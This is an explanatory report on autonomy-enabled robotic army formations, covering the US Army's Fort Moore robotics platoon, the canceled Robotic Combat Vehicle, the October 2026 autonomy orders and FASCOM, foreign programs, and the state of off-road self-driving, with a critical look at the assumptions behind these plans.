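# Autonomy-enabled robotic formations: what they are and how they would change ground combat

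## What is an autonomy-enabled formation, and why do armies want one?

An autonomy-enabled formation is an army unit whose organization, tactics and tasks depend on machines that do part of the work without continuous human control. The machines are mostly ground vehicles and small drones, with software that steers them and finds possible targets in their video. Most public information about such units comes from the US Army, which began with a single platoon.

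In September 2023 an infantry company that tests new equipment at Fort Moore, Georgia (since renamed Fort Benning), set up that platoon. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes how its 18 soldiers attack. First, five soldiers in a light truck launch a reconnaissance drone to film the routes ahead and the places where the commander expects the enemy. If they find a worthwhile target, they can send an armed drone that drops up to four munitions, each roughly equivalent to an 81 mm mortar round. They can also launch a loitering munition, a small flying bomb that circles and then dives into its target. Ground robots called ORIGIN follow the drones. They are load carriers that engineers have rebuilt to take other equipment, here a machine gun on a remote-controlled mount. Nine soldiers run this ground section, and some of them also steer four-legged robots into places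 the soldiers can't see into. The section leader directs the robots' guns as he would direct human machine gunners, to keep the objective under continuous fire, and the rifle squads come last.

A commander in this kind of attack has to keep three lines in order on the map: the drones, then the ground robots, then the forward line of his own troops. In exercises, including a large one in the California desert in March 2024, the air section destroyed entire platoons and armored vehicles before any soldier fired a shot. The ground robots drew fire away from soldiers, but Young and Winstead concede that the robots' ruggedness, power supply and remote control still need much work. Both writers were close to the experiment, and their article doesn't compare the formation with an ordinary platoon attacking the same objective. It therefore shows that the scheme can work, but not how much better it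 is than using an ordinary platoon.

### Formations and echelons

In army usage, a formation is a whole unit, including its people, equipment, chain of command and practiced way of fighting. Lt. Gen. Robert Rasch, then head of the US Army office that rushes new technology to troops, said in a 2023 Army Times article that "we fight as formations", not as individual systems or soldiers. A robot adds nothing to a formation until someone is assigned to operate it, someone else can repair it, and the commander has a plan that uses it.

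Armies stack their units in levels called echelons. The sizes below are typical and vary a good deal between countries.

- A platoon has around 30 soldiers under a junior officer. It fights over a few hundred meters, usually against an enemy its soldiers can see.
- A company combines three or four platoons, 100 to 200 soldiers in all. Its captain can have one platoon shoot while another moves.
- A battalion has several companies and 500 to 1,000 soldiers. It is the lowest echelon with a proper planning staff, and Young and Winstead propose to place the robotics platoon here, as a specialist unit that supports the rifle companies.
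- A brigade, at 3,000 to 5,000 soldiers, adds artillery, engineers and supply troops to several battalions. It can fight on its own for some days.
- A division commands several brigades and 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers. It decides which brigade gets the scarce helicopters, rockets and bridges.
- A corps directs two or more divisions. It plans days ahead and attacks targets far behind the enemy's front.

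Armies want robots for different jobs at different echelons. A platoon wants to know what is behind a wall, while a corps wants a screen of scouts across a whole front or a lane through a minefield wide enough for a division. The American experiments started at the lowest echelons. In October 2026 the Army's acting chief of staff, Gen. Christopher LaNeve, asked for units at the corps level. He gave a new command, FASCOM, the job of developing autonomous capabilities for the corps, including armored reconnaissance, breaching and long-range fires, as Lawrence reported in *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command* (2026).

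### The machines, and how much they do alone

These formations rely mainly on three kinds of system. Combat vehicles are uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs) that scout or fight alongside crewed armor and infantry; the ORIGIN, armed with a machine gun, is a light example. Targeting systems are mainly software that finds and labels possible targets in sensor data, presents them to a person, and passes the chosen ones to a gun, rocket launcher or drone. Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) assets find and watch the enemy. They include drones, robot dogs, cameras on masts, and a rolling robot that a soldier throws through a window. These categories overlap because the same vehicle can carry different equipment. An ORIGIN can carry a machine gun on one mission and a mast camera on the next, and its chassis was first used to haul infantry equipment.

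These machines range from fully dependent on a human operator to fully independent. The most dependent are teleoperated, meaning a person drives or aims them over a data link. *These terrifying robots could be the future of war* (Noone, 2026) describes an action near Dobropillya in eastern Ukraine, where a five-man Russian squad had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and occupied some small buildings. Ukrainian operators killed all five with three drones and two UGVs carrying heavy machine guns. No Ukrainian infantry took part, but human operators controlled every machine. Machines with slightly more autonomy can travel between points that an operator marks on a map. The Fort Moore platoon's reconnaissance drones could fly this way or under manual control.

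Under supervised autonomy, a machine carries out a task itself while a person watches and can intervene. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes a demonstration at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on October 15, 2026. It used four vehicles from a program on driverless off-road driving run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. One vehicle climbed a hill, guided by satellite imagery, while the other three waited. Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped. Two more vehicles moved up in support, and a simulated rocket strike hit a target about 300 yards away. One operator supervised all four vehicles, and the system left a human to review the findings and decide whether to launch an explosive drone.

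At the far end of the range, a person gives the machine a goal and the machine does everything else, including planning the route, navigating without GPS, identifying the target and choosing how to strike. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), concludes that nobody has fielded a system that does all of this, with a Russian drone called the V2U coming closest. Individual functions, such as target recognition and help with navigation, are already routine in Ukraine.

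Autonomy applies to particular tasks, so a machine can perform one task autonomously and depend on a human for another. At Fort Knox, the vehicles drove themselves, but a human made the decision to strike. The Pentagon's directive on the subject defines an autonomous weapon by targeting alone, as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." That definition covers a fixed turret that picks and fires at its own targets, but not a self-driving vehicle that waits for permission to shoot. CSIS would go further and also count software that selects targets and assigns weapons to them as a weapon system, even when it runs on a server far from the weapons.

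### A working test

A workable test of whether a unit is autonomy-enabled is whether its organization and tactics would fail without its machines. An ordinary unit equipped with drones could lose them and still operate in its normal way, though it would see somewhat less.

The Fort Moore platoon meets the organizational test, because without its robots it is 18 infantry soldiers in a few light trucks, with two sections that have no job. The battalion around it does not, since its rifle companies could still attack as ordinary infantry. The U.S. Army's *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems* describes a three-week leaders' course in which students play the commander of an armor company with robots attached. That company also fails the test, because it is still built around its tanks. The British Army took two German-made Gereon UGVs to Kenya in 2026 and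 linked them into its digital targeting network as forward scouts, which *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* (Szondy, 2026) reports as a first. Two scouts on an exercise do not amount to a formation, however useful they are.

Lt. Gen. Ross Coffman of Army Futures Command, the US headquarters then in charge of modernization, used an analogy for the same difference in a Defense News interview carried by Army Times. He said that sometimes a robot exists to get a human into a good position, and sometimes robots are like working dogs, whose handlers get them into position to do what only the dog can do. A unit whose people mainly act as handlers would easily pass the test.

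The Fort Moore platoon fits the word "autonomy" less well. Young and Winstead describe about nine reusable machines: three ORIGINs, two robot dogs, two small drones, one larger reconnaissance drone and one armed drone. That is two soldiers for every machine. The robot dogs need constant driving, and each ORIGIN has both an operator and a gunner. So the platoon depends completely on robots but only a little on autonomy. The same is true of the action near Dobropillya. Much of what people now call autonomous warfare is remote control, and it matters which of the two an exercise or battle has tested.

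Armies use the label more loosely than the test allows. The US Army adopted its own term, human-machine integrated formation, in 2023, before it knew what one would be. "We're not sure yet what the integrated formations will look like," Brig. Gen. Geoffrey Norman said that October, as quoted in Aliotta (2023), *Future of human-machine integration must bring right mix of robotic elements*. Lt. Col. Jonathan Judy was later more specific, according to Breaking Defense. He described platoons in armor and infantry versions, each with ground and air machines, their payloads, and a crewed control vehicle from which soldiers operate them. The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026) shows that by February 2026 "Integrated Formations" was on the organization chart of the Army's autonomy purchasing office. The chart has one team for reconnaissance, screening and breaching, which works with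 the 1st Cavalry Division, and another for target identification and automated calls for artillery fire, which works with the 4th Infantry Division. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up* describes these teams as the centerpiece of the office. But a division that tries out machines for such a team remains a normal division, so whether an announced "formation" meets the test depends on what would remain of the unit without its machines.

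### Multi-domain operations

Officers justify these units with a theory, called multi-domain operations, of how a war against Russia or China would go. Its fullest statement is *The U.S. Army in Multi-Domain Operations, 2028* (Pamphlet 525-3-1), a concept published in December 2018 by the Army's former Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC).

The pamphlet starts with a problem called stand-off. Russia and China have built layers of long-range missiles, air defenses, rockets and artillery, along with the sensors to aim them. An American force on its way to help an ally would come under attack at sea, in port, on the road and at the front. The layers are meant to inflict unacceptable losses early and let Russia or China finish the campaign within days, before the United States can respond effectively. TRADOC's planners saw this as a deliberate answer to AirLand Battle, the American doctrine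 of the 1980s, and to the American habit of bombing an enemy for weeks before the ground attack.

The solution begins with Army forces striking the enemy's long-range weapons to penetrate the layers of defense, so that friendly forces can enter the theater. They then "dis-integrate" the defense by destroying the command posts, sensors and other parts that connect it, so that the surviving launchers and batteries no longer work together. Ground forces exploit the opening and defeat the enemy's units before the gap closes. Competition short of war comes before and after these steps. "Convergence," the rapid combination of land, air, sea, space and cyber capabilities, with jamming and information operations, against one weak point at one time, is supposed to make the sequence possible.

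Multi-domain operations became doctrine with the 2022 edition of *FM 3-0 Operations*, the U.S. Army's main operations manual, which was last updated in March 2025. As the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) quotes the manual, they are the combined use of Army and joint capabilities to "create and exploit relative advantages," defeat enemy forces and consolidate gains. That definition is broad enough to cover almost any competent use of an army, so the 2018 text remains the better guide to the problem the Army had in mind. In *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)*, a commentary on the new edition, retired Special Forces colonel Maxwell (2025) rates the idea as more sophisticated than AirLand Battle but wonders who its public champions are.

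Robots had a minor place in the theory from the beginning. Gen. Mark Milley's foreword to the pamphlet lists robotics among the technologies changing the character of war. In 2019 Gen. John Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, went further. After watching soldiers use robotic breaching vehicles in an exercise, he said robotic combat vehicles, "either completely autonomous or semi-autonomous as wingmen," were the one thing most likely to change how the Army fights (Kimmons, 2019, *Robotic combat vehicles could change way Army looks, fights*).

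The theory describes war on a much larger scale than these machines operate, though. The layers in the pamphlet reach across countries, and opening them takes missiles, aircraft, jamming and cyberattacks. A UGV with a machine gun affects the next kilometer or two. It could plausibly be used in the exploitation, when ground forces have to get through whatever defenses survive. The pamphlet also assigns Army units to "stimulate, see, and strike" the enemy, which means to provoke a hidden defense into revealing itself, locate it and hit it. A robot that drives at a suspected position until somebody shoots at it does this on a small scale.

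The Congressional Research Service cites a 2024 commentary that criticizes new concepts of this kind as overconfident about technology, especially communications, because nearly everything in multi-domain operations depends on connections that hold in combat. The Army replies that its wargames already assume jammed, weak and intermittent links, and that it is working on remedies in training, organization and equipment. That is a fair answer about planning, but it does not settle whether a unit of remotely operated machines, which depends more on its links than any infantry battalion does, can fight when those links are degraded.

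### The argument for first contact by machine

The case for robots at the front does not need the whole of multi-domain operations. It runs as follows.

Sensors have become so common that a force on the move can rarely hide. In May 2025, the Army's civilian head and its top general wrote in *Letter to the Force* (Driscoll and George, 2025) that "sensors and decoys are everywhere" and that autonomous systems are getting deadlier and cheaper. An enemy who finds a force can now hit it with guided artillery or a cheap drone. Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to CSIS. Attacks traditionally require troops to gather in large numbers, which makes them the best target.

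An attacker still has to advance, and seldom knows exactly where the defender is. The classic way to find out is to move forward until someone opens fire. Soldiers call this first contact, and it favors the defender, who has chosen the ground and often shoots first. The attacking soldiers discover a minefield or an ambush by entering it. Gen. James Rainey, who led Army Futures Command after Murray, made avoiding this central to his case in the summer of 2023. "We should never again trade blood for first contact," he told soldiers at Fort Liberty, North Carolina. He gave the example of a river crossing, where the crew of the assault bridge should not have to discover where the enemy is. The slogan "no blood for first contact" comes from this campaign.

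So a machine should go first. A defender who fires at it gives away his position and spends ammunition on a robot. If he holds fire, the robot keeps advancing with its cameras on, and it may be armed. Either way, the attacker learns something before putting soldiers in danger. The soldiers then bypass the strongpoint or assault it, knowing the risks of the ground they cross. They also do the work Rainey wanted to reserve for people, above all making ethical decisions in combat.

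This reasoning has since entered U.S. Army doctrine. The Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance'* (2026) describes two imperatives added in the March 2025 edition of FM 3-0. The first is to guard against an enemy who is always watching. The second is to make contact with "sensors, unmanned systems, or the smallest element possible." Armies have long sent a few soldiers ahead of many, and the manual lists machines as another way to do the same thing.

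Army leaders in 2026 claim more than that. John (2026), *U.S. Army Activates CPE Mission Autonomy*, reports that Maj. Gen. Clair Gill spoke of changing "the very art of maneuver" at the launch of the autonomy purchasing office. In October LaNeve said "This goes beyond drones" and described autonomy in every function of the Army, from fires to logistics. Rainey wanted to spare the soldiers at the very front, whereas Gill and LaNeve expect armies to fight differently, which is a much bigger claim and needs much more evidence. The Fort Knox demonstration fit Rainey's more modest aim. It answered a request from US European Command, the headquarters for American forces in Europe, which wanted to explore whether such vehicles could find enemy forces ahead of its troops.

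Advocates of the argument also tend to pass over a tension in it. If sensors watch everyone all the time, as the argument assumes, they also watch the soldiers waiting two kilometers behind the robots, and a defender with drones can ignore the robots and attack the soldiers. Sending robots ahead protects people best against stationary, short-range dangers such as mines, ambushes, or a machine gun in a cellar. It protects them much less against a drone that can fly over the robots. The experiment at Fort Moore had a smaller, related problem. Riflemen in the lead platoon often opened fire before the robots had absorbed the first contact, and so put themselves back into the fight that the robots were meant to take on.

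### Five assumptions

For robots to change ground combat in the way Army leaders hope, five things have to be true.

1. Vehicles can drive themselves across country. Rasch in 2023 called off-road autonomy "still hard" and dependent on relatively expensive sensors. The Fort Knox vehicles managed a hill on a training range three years later, which is progress, though on ground that no enemy had mined or shelled. Where this assumption fails, every robot needs a driver. The unit still gains distance from danger, but it gains no numbers.

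2. The data links hold, or the machines can do without them. CSIS calls the link to the operator the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share: cut it by jamming, terrain or distance and most of them are scrap. A unit can do some of the damage itself. Young and Winstead warn that robots, drones and radios will jam one another unless commanders plan who uses which frequency. They also found that a drone in the role of a flying relay let the ground robots work farther out, but that relay is one more machine for the enemy to shoot down.

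3. Software can tell targets from other things. In an essay that the Modern War Institute's *The Autonomy Papers* (2025) reprints, Jules Hurst explains the basic difficulty: recognition software works reliably when conditions match the examples it learned from. He cites a test in which software that easily identified vehicles on the road made startling errors once the vehicles had rolled over. A battlefield is full of burned, overturned and camouflaged vehicles. The essay is older than the collection, and Hurst himself expected methods that generalize better, so his warning identifies what to test and should not pass for a measurement of current software. A human check before firing limits the harm from false alarms, but each one costs the operator time.

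4. The army can replace the machines it loses. A robot that goes first will often be a robot that does not come back. Take some invented round numbers: a battalion that starts with 20 robots, loses four a day and receives two a day has none left after ten days, and from then on its soldiers make first contact again. Price therefore matters as much as performance. Rasch said he wanted to avoid a "really, really expensive robot" that the Army would then hesitate to risk. Better sensors for driving and for recognizing targets push the price in exactly that direction, so success on the first and third assumptions can undermine this one.

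5. Contact by machines lets soldiers advance at lower cost. This can fail even if everything else works. Suppose, again with invented round numbers, that a company must cross ground with a one-in-two chance of a hidden enemy position, and that it loses ten soldiers if it walks into one. Its expected loss is five. Robots that go first expose the position four times out of five when it is there, and the company can then deal with it from a distance without loss. The expected loss drops to one. But the robots are slow, and while they search, the company waits within reach of enemy drones. If the wait costs three soldiers on average, the total is four and the robots have saved one life. If it costs five, the total is six, and the company would have done better to cross without them.

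## Which robotic units exist or are planned?

The US Army has tested a robotic platoon, canceled the vehicle it wanted for larger robotic units, and then ordered new units larger than any it has tested. Most other armies are also still running trials and announcing plans. Ukraine is the main exception, since it already fights with units built around ground robots.

Armies announce units long before the units exist. In the table, "fielded" means a unit has its people and machines and can go to war with them. "Tested" means soldiers have used the machines in experiments, and "ordered" means a leader has signed a document.

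| Unit | Size | Machines | Task | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics platoon, Fort Benning (US) | 18 soldiers | Armed ground robots, robot dogs, drones | Lead an infantry attack | Tested from September 2023 |
| Human-machine integrated platoons (US) | Platoon | Ground and air robots | Fight alongside infantry and armor | Planned for fiscal 2027 |
| Corps-level units (US) | Not settled | Different in each unit | Fires, watercraft, armored reconnaissance, breaching, helicopter teams, aerial surveillance | Ordered in October 2026 |
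| FASCOM (US) | Over 25,000 people in the command it replaces | Experimental equipment | Develop and test the units above | Exists, as a renamed headquarters |
| Autonomous Warfare Command (US, all services) | Four-star headquarters | Drones and robots of every kind | Buy them and adapt them quickly | Ordered; first capability due October 1, 2027 |
| Pendragon (France) | One unit | Ground robots and drones | Ground combat | In development, with a 2027 target |
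| British equipment mix | Whole army | Crewed, reusable and single-use systems | All combat tasks | Policy since 2025; some UGVs tested |
| Unmanned Systems Forces (Russia) | A branch of the armed forces | Mostly drones | Reconnaissance and strikes | Fielded |
| Chinese robotic units | Unknown | Armed UGVs, four-legged robots | Scouting, assault, mine clearing | Machines on display; units unclear |

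### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

The American plans began with robotic combat vehicles (RCVs). In 2019, when Gen. Murray was promoting them, the Army wanted three classes, as a hedge on how expensive a robot could be before its loss became a serious problem. Commanders could accept losing the light RCV, which would weigh less than 10 tons so that a helicopter could carry it. The medium one, at 10 to 20 tons, would fit into a C-130 transport plane and carry a cannon or several antitank missiles. The heavy one, at 20 to 30 tons, would be able to destroy any enemy tank and survive about as well as a crewed vehicle.

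Only the two smaller classes got their own prototypes. In January 2020 the Army ordered four light vehicles from QinetiQ North America and four medium ones from Textron. That summer, at Fort Carson in Colorado, soldiers in two modified Bradley fighting vehicles operated four old M113 troop carriers, fitted with remote-control kits as stand-ins for the robots. In 2022 the Army repeated the experiment at Fort Hood, Texas, with a whole company and the new prototypes.

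In 2023 the Army dropped the three classes in favor of one light vehicle that could carry different equipment. That September it paid four companies to build competing prototypes, and it planned to equip the first unit in fiscal 2028.

The RCV program ended in May 2025. On May 1, Driscoll and George had told the force that the Army would reexamine all its requirements and "eliminate unnecessary ones." Army leaders' stated reason for dropping the RCV was that drones costing less than $1,000 could destroy a vehicle costing around $3 million. Inside Unmanned Systems attributes the same reasoning to Brig. Gen. Anthony Gibbs, the first head of the Army's autonomy purchasing office. Small drones with warheads had made expensive ground vehicles less likely to survive, so the Army turned to what Gibbs calls "trivial mass," meaning large numbers of machines that it can accept losing.

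The comparison with drones is fair, but it applies equally to tanks, which cost more than the RCV and carry crews. It counts most against a robot that is too expensive to lose and too lightly protected to survive. The Army also never gave up on robotic combat vehicles. They were back on its priority list in October 2026, with a deadline of fiscal 2028, the year the canceled RCV would have reached its first unit.

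### The platoon at Fort Moore

During the RCV's last redesign, the infantry was experimenting with smaller machines. The robotics platoon at Fort Moore belongs to A Company of the 1st Battalion, 29th Infantry Regiment, which is the Army's only dedicated experimental force. Young and Winstead describe how the platoon's 18 soldiers are divided.

- The headquarters has four: the platoon leader, the platoon sergeant, a radio operator who also drives for the leader, and a driver for the sergeant. The leader and the sergeant have separate trucks so that they can be in different places when something goes wrong.
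- The air section splits into a "hunter" team for the reconnaissance drone and a "killer" team for the armed drone and the loitering munitions.
- The ground section has a leader and three teams, each with one ORIGIN. Two of the teams have an extra soldier for a robot dog.

This arrangement was for the experiments. The platoon's basic structure is a headquarters and two squads. Each squad has both air and ground machines, so that a battalion can split the platoon and give two rifle companies roughly the same help. Young and Winstead prefer to keep the platoon together, because one leader can then time the drones and ground robots to support each other.

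The platoon is described as the smallest version expected to work in an operation, but its design also depended on which soldiers the company could spare and which machines industry and the Army's laboratories could supply. The design is therefore weak evidence about the right size for such a unit. A platoon with six ORIGINs, or none, might do better, but nobody compared them.

The 18 soldiers were all infantrymen, and with help from the manufacturers' technicians they could use all the equipment after only a week. After about two weeks they had mastered it, including troubleshooting. They then practiced planning without troops, and finally fought exercises against opponents who were free to act as they chose.

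Much of the platoon's equipment was borrowed or provisional. The ORIGIN was an experimental vehicle that the Army had not adopted for regular purchase. Anduril, a defense company, had lent the larger reconnaissance drone while competing for the contract to supply that type of drone. The armed drone was also a stand-in, and the platoon used substitutes for loitering munitions even though the Army had a regular program for them. The main exception was the small reconnaissance drones, which the Army was already issuing to ordinary units. In 2024, another battalion could have copied the platoon's organization but not ordered the same equipment through the normal supply system.

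### The platoons promised for fiscal 2027

After the experiment, the Army planned to form regular units and promised its first human-machine integrated platoons for fiscal 2027. Young and Winstead expected the Army's rapid-technology office to give two sets of prototype equipment to two ordinary units, which would work out tactics and report what they learned.

Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026, and runs through September 2027, so the Army can still meet its date. But the plan has become vaguer. The fiscal 2026 budget has a line called "Autonomy Formation," and the autonomy purchasing office has "Integrated Formations" teams, but neither is a platoon with its own soldiers, robots and place in a battalion.

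Part of the difficulty came from how the Army bought equipment. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, two offices managed its ground robots, two more managed its drones, and several others managed its command systems. Each worked largely on its own, and the unit that received the products had to make them work together. Incompatible products are a bigger problem for a robotic platoon than for an ordinary one, because the soldier controlling the ground robots has little use for a drone that can't send him its video.

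The Army created the autonomy purchasing office in 2026 to close this gap. Breaking Defense reported in July that the Army had decided in May to move the office to a different acquisition portfolio. The official explanation was that the move would better organize work that cuts across portfolios. That may well be right, but it also meant that the office responsible for integration was being reorganized in its first year.

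### The orders of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, Adam Telle, the acting Army secretary, signed a memo called "Army Autonomous Initiatives." Demarest (2026), in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*, was the first to report it. Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, explains which official has to do what:

1. The vice chief of staff has to establish FASCOM.
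2. The assistant secretary who oversees weapons buying has to put a single executive in charge of purchasing the Army's priority autonomous systems, and has to give priority to fielding several types of them no later than fiscal 2028.
3. The staff office that designs units has to work out quickly how autonomous systems fit into at least six existing types of unit: aviation, armor, fires, sustainment (supply and repair), engineer and training units.
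4. The assistant secretary for personnel has to add positions for drone and robotics specialists to all applicable units.

The fiscal 2028 deadline applies to a list of equipment: fires, combat vehicles, resupply boats, breaching machines, reconnaissance and targeting systems, and drones and robots that work alongside crewed vehicles and aircraft. Demarest describes the same list as a focus for the current fiscal year, which fits Scanlon's account if buying starts now and deliveries arrive by September 2028. Either way, the Army could meet the deadline by delivering equipment, such as breaching robots for an engineer battalion, before any unit has learned to fight with it.

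Lawrence reports that Gen. LaNeve created FASCOM by renaming an existing headquarters, the Futures and Concepts Command. The U.S. Army had activated that command only in February 2026, with more than 25,000 people worldwide who write concepts, run experiments, decide what equipment the Army needs and do research. The commands under it include the Army's main development laboratories and its medical research. A three-star general will lead FASCOM, as one led its predecessor. It makes sense to give experimental units to an organization that already runs experiments, but the renaming did not give the Army a robotic force of 25,000.

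LaNeve's instructions for the new corps-level units list autonomous fires, autonomous watercraft, armored reconnaissance, breaching, helicopters that work with drones, and aerial surveillance. On the same day, officials gave a second, partly overlapping list of "capability-based formations" for long-range fires, protection, tanks, logistics and breaching. An Army spokesman told Scanlon that details of structure, command and mission would come later, so the number and size of the units are probably still undecided.

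It is also only partly clear which corps will host the units. Federal News Network's *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare* (2026) links the plan to I, III, V and XVIII Corps. I Corps focuses on the Pacific, III Corps has much of the Army's armor, V Corps covers Europe, and XVIII Corps has the airborne troops. The boats might go to I Corps and the armored scouts to III Corps, but this is a guess based on geography and equipment.

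More is known about three of the planned types:

- For watercraft, the Army wants up to 100 uncrewed boats and also wants to add autonomous functions to vessels that have crews, as Trevithick (2026), in *How The U.S. Army’s 'Navy' Aims To Go More Autonomous*, reports. The plan is for the Pacific, where an army has to supply its troops across water.
- For breaching, soldiers at Fort Bragg in North Carolina have begun tests. In an experiment called Project Sandhills 2.0, which Defense News' *Recap* (2026) describes, they planned routes for small Bumblebee V2 drones and flew them to find out how uncrewed systems could help troops get through defended obstacles. Flying drones over an obstacle is a good deal easier than driving a machine through a minefield, so this tests only part of the job.
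- For helicopters, crews at Fort Rucker in Alabama have started to work with drones. The Army wants pilots to use the drones' sensors to aim at targets beyond the horizon. Fort Rucker has also become the Army's center for drone autonomy.

A reconnaissance unit in which robots do the scouting would clearly be autonomy-enabled, while an armor battalion that receives a few robots under the third directive would not. The memo includes directives for both. The corps-level units are the more radical experiment, but the third directive could affect far more soldiers because it applies to ordinary units across the Army.

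Army officials are confident about the technology. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, pointed to Coco, a small robot that delivers goods in cities, and said that if it can find its way, "surely your Army can figure this out." The comparison is reasonable for moving supplies well behind the front, but less so near the front, because a delivery robot travels on pavement with good maps and doesn't face jamming or attack.

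### Drone and robotics specialists

The memo's fourth directive concerns two existing specialties. The 15X is an enlisted tactical drone specialist. The 390A is a robotics technician with the rank of warrant officer, the Army's grade for technical experts. According to Demarest, the Army was calling 15X its newest role in August 2026. The first group of 390A technicians graduated in October, and some of them will go to the experimental units that FASCOM supports.

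A position entitles a battalion to a robotics technician, but a school still has to train one. The Army can add positions to every applicable unit faster than it can train technicians, so it will have many more positions than graduates for some time.

It is also unclear whether armies need specialists. Young and Winstead thought that soldiers of any specialty could serve in the robotics platoon, and their infantrymen learned the machines in two weeks. That suggests a separate career may be unnecessary. It might even do harm if riflemen come to regard robots as someone else's job. But two weeks of training with the manufacturers nearby is little evidence that infantrymen could keep robots running for months in the field. Infantrymen also move on to other assignments and take their experience with them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this second point when he called for "institutional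 knowledge and career paths" in autonomous warfare. Specialists are probably most needed for repair and for connecting different systems, since most soldiers seem able to learn to steer a robot.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Telle's memo came one day after a larger announcement. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth launched a four-star command for drones and robots in all the services in a September 30 speech. The command would have "service-like authorities." US Special Operations Command has powers of this kind, which let it buy some of its own equipment and train its own people without waiting for the Army or the Navy. Hegseth argued that Ukraine's success came from a system built to adapt quickly rather than from any single type of drone. He wants engineers, companies and front-line operators to improve the machines together in short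 cycles.

The command does not exist yet. A temporary team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it, under Owen West, who took leave as director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. The name refers to the battle of 1415 in which English archers beat a larger French army. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports the dates that West and Strasiser set on November 30:

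- By December 4, 2026, Project Agincourt was to send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics.
- By December 31, it is to consult Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment and act like a service.
- By January 7, 2027, the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander.
- By October 1, 2027, the command is to reach initial operational capability, the point at which it can do a first, limited part of its job.

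The second date is the least certain because, according to Vincent, a new command of this type needs legislation. West and Strasiser write that if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." A command created that way could start on time, but it would have only the powers the secretary already holds and can delegate. The Pentagon also wants roughly $50 billion from Congress for autonomous systems.

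The Army's immediate problem is that too many people may be in charge of the same robots. Telle's new purchasing executive is supposed to have single authority over the Army's priority autonomous systems. But the Pentagon's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* had already put uncrewed ground systems, small and medium drones, and the software for autonomy and swarming under one manager for all the services. The Pentagon describes that manager as the "single joint integrator" for such programs, according to Breaking Defense. The Autonomous Warfare Command would add a third authority. These roles can fit together if, for instance, the joint manager sets common standards and the Army buys the vehicles. But until someone settles who does what, the Army risks repeating at a higher level the split that made its robots hard to combine.

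### France and Britain

The French Army and the defense ministry's agency for artificial intelligence presented the Pendragon project in 2025. They want to start with a single combat unit of ground robots and drones under human command, with a first demonstration in 2026 and a deployable unit in 2027. Much of the work goes into software that lets different machines act as a group, so that a commander can assign a task to the unit without directing each robot. If it works as planned, Pendragon will qualify as a robotic formation more clearly than any American unit, because very little of it would remain without the robots. The design is also riskier, because it depends on the kind of autonomy that the Fort Moore platoon mostly did not use.

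Britain, by contrast, has set a target for its whole army. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 calls for a mix of 20 percent crewed systems, 40 percent reusable uncrewed systems, and 40 percent single-use systems such as shells, missiles and one-way attack drones. This gives a clear enough picture of how a future brigade might fight, with a few crewed vehicles in the rear, robots and drones in front of them, and a great deal of ammunition. But the percentages are hard to measure because they depend on what is counted. Shells alone would far outnumber everything else if the army counted items, while a modest fleet of tanks could use up the crewed share if it counted cost. The target also doesn't specify who operates the robots or which unit owns them. Britain's two Gereon scouts in Kenya are part of the testing needed to settle those questions.

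### China and Russia

Outsiders know much more about China's ground robots than about any units that use them. At the parade in Beijing on September 3, 2025, the Chinese army displayed uncrewed ground vehicles for scouting and assault, mine clearing, and infantry squad support. State television has also shown soldiers training with armed four-legged robots, which it calls robot wolves. This is good evidence that the machines exist and that at least some troops train with them, but it doesn't show how many China has, whether they drive themselves, or whether any battalion depends on them.

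An announced robotic unit may have little practical effect, as Russia's experience shows. In April 2021, Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu announced the army's first unit of strike robots. It would use the Uran-9, an armed UGV that had done badly in Syria in 2018, when operators repeatedly lost contact with it. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began ten months after the announcement, but the unit has played no visible part in the fighting.

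Russia has since built organizations around drones. In 2024 it set up the Rubicon center to develop drone tactics and send its own teams to the front, and in 2025 it created a separate branch for uncrewed systems. Both are in combat, which puts Russia ahead of the United States in fielding such organizations. Russia's ground robots play a smaller role, mostly carrying supplies for ordinary units and sometimes joining an assault.

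## How well can a ground vehicle drive itself off road?

Light vehicles can now drive themselves for several kilometers at a time across desert and scrub, at up to 48 km/h and without satellite navigation. Occasionally one gets stuck or heads for something dangerous and a person has to step in, which engineers call an intervention. For a unit with many robots, the distance between interventions matters more than top speed, but public accounts often leave it out. *RACER's finish line* (2026), DARPA's closing account of its off-road driving program, doesn't give it.

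### From sensors to steering

The driving software is called a stack because each layer works on the output of the layer below. *AlphaTruck* (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete stack for a one-fifth-scale truck built at the University of Texas and the Army Research Laboratory. The truck weighs 11 to 13 kg and drives itself off road at 22 to 36 km/h. Full-size vehicles go through much the same steps with more sensors and larger computers.

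The truck's main sensor is a lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses to measure the shape of the ground. A camera adds color and texture, which help distinguish grass from rock, and has a longer range than the lidar. According to Army Technology, DARPA's vehicles carry several lidars, radar, infrared cameras and pairs of cameras that measure depth. Radar gives a coarser picture but works through dust and smoke that scatter laser light. These sensors produce four terabytes of data an hour, according to DARPA (2022), and the vehicle has to process it on board because a link to a more powerful computer may not be available.

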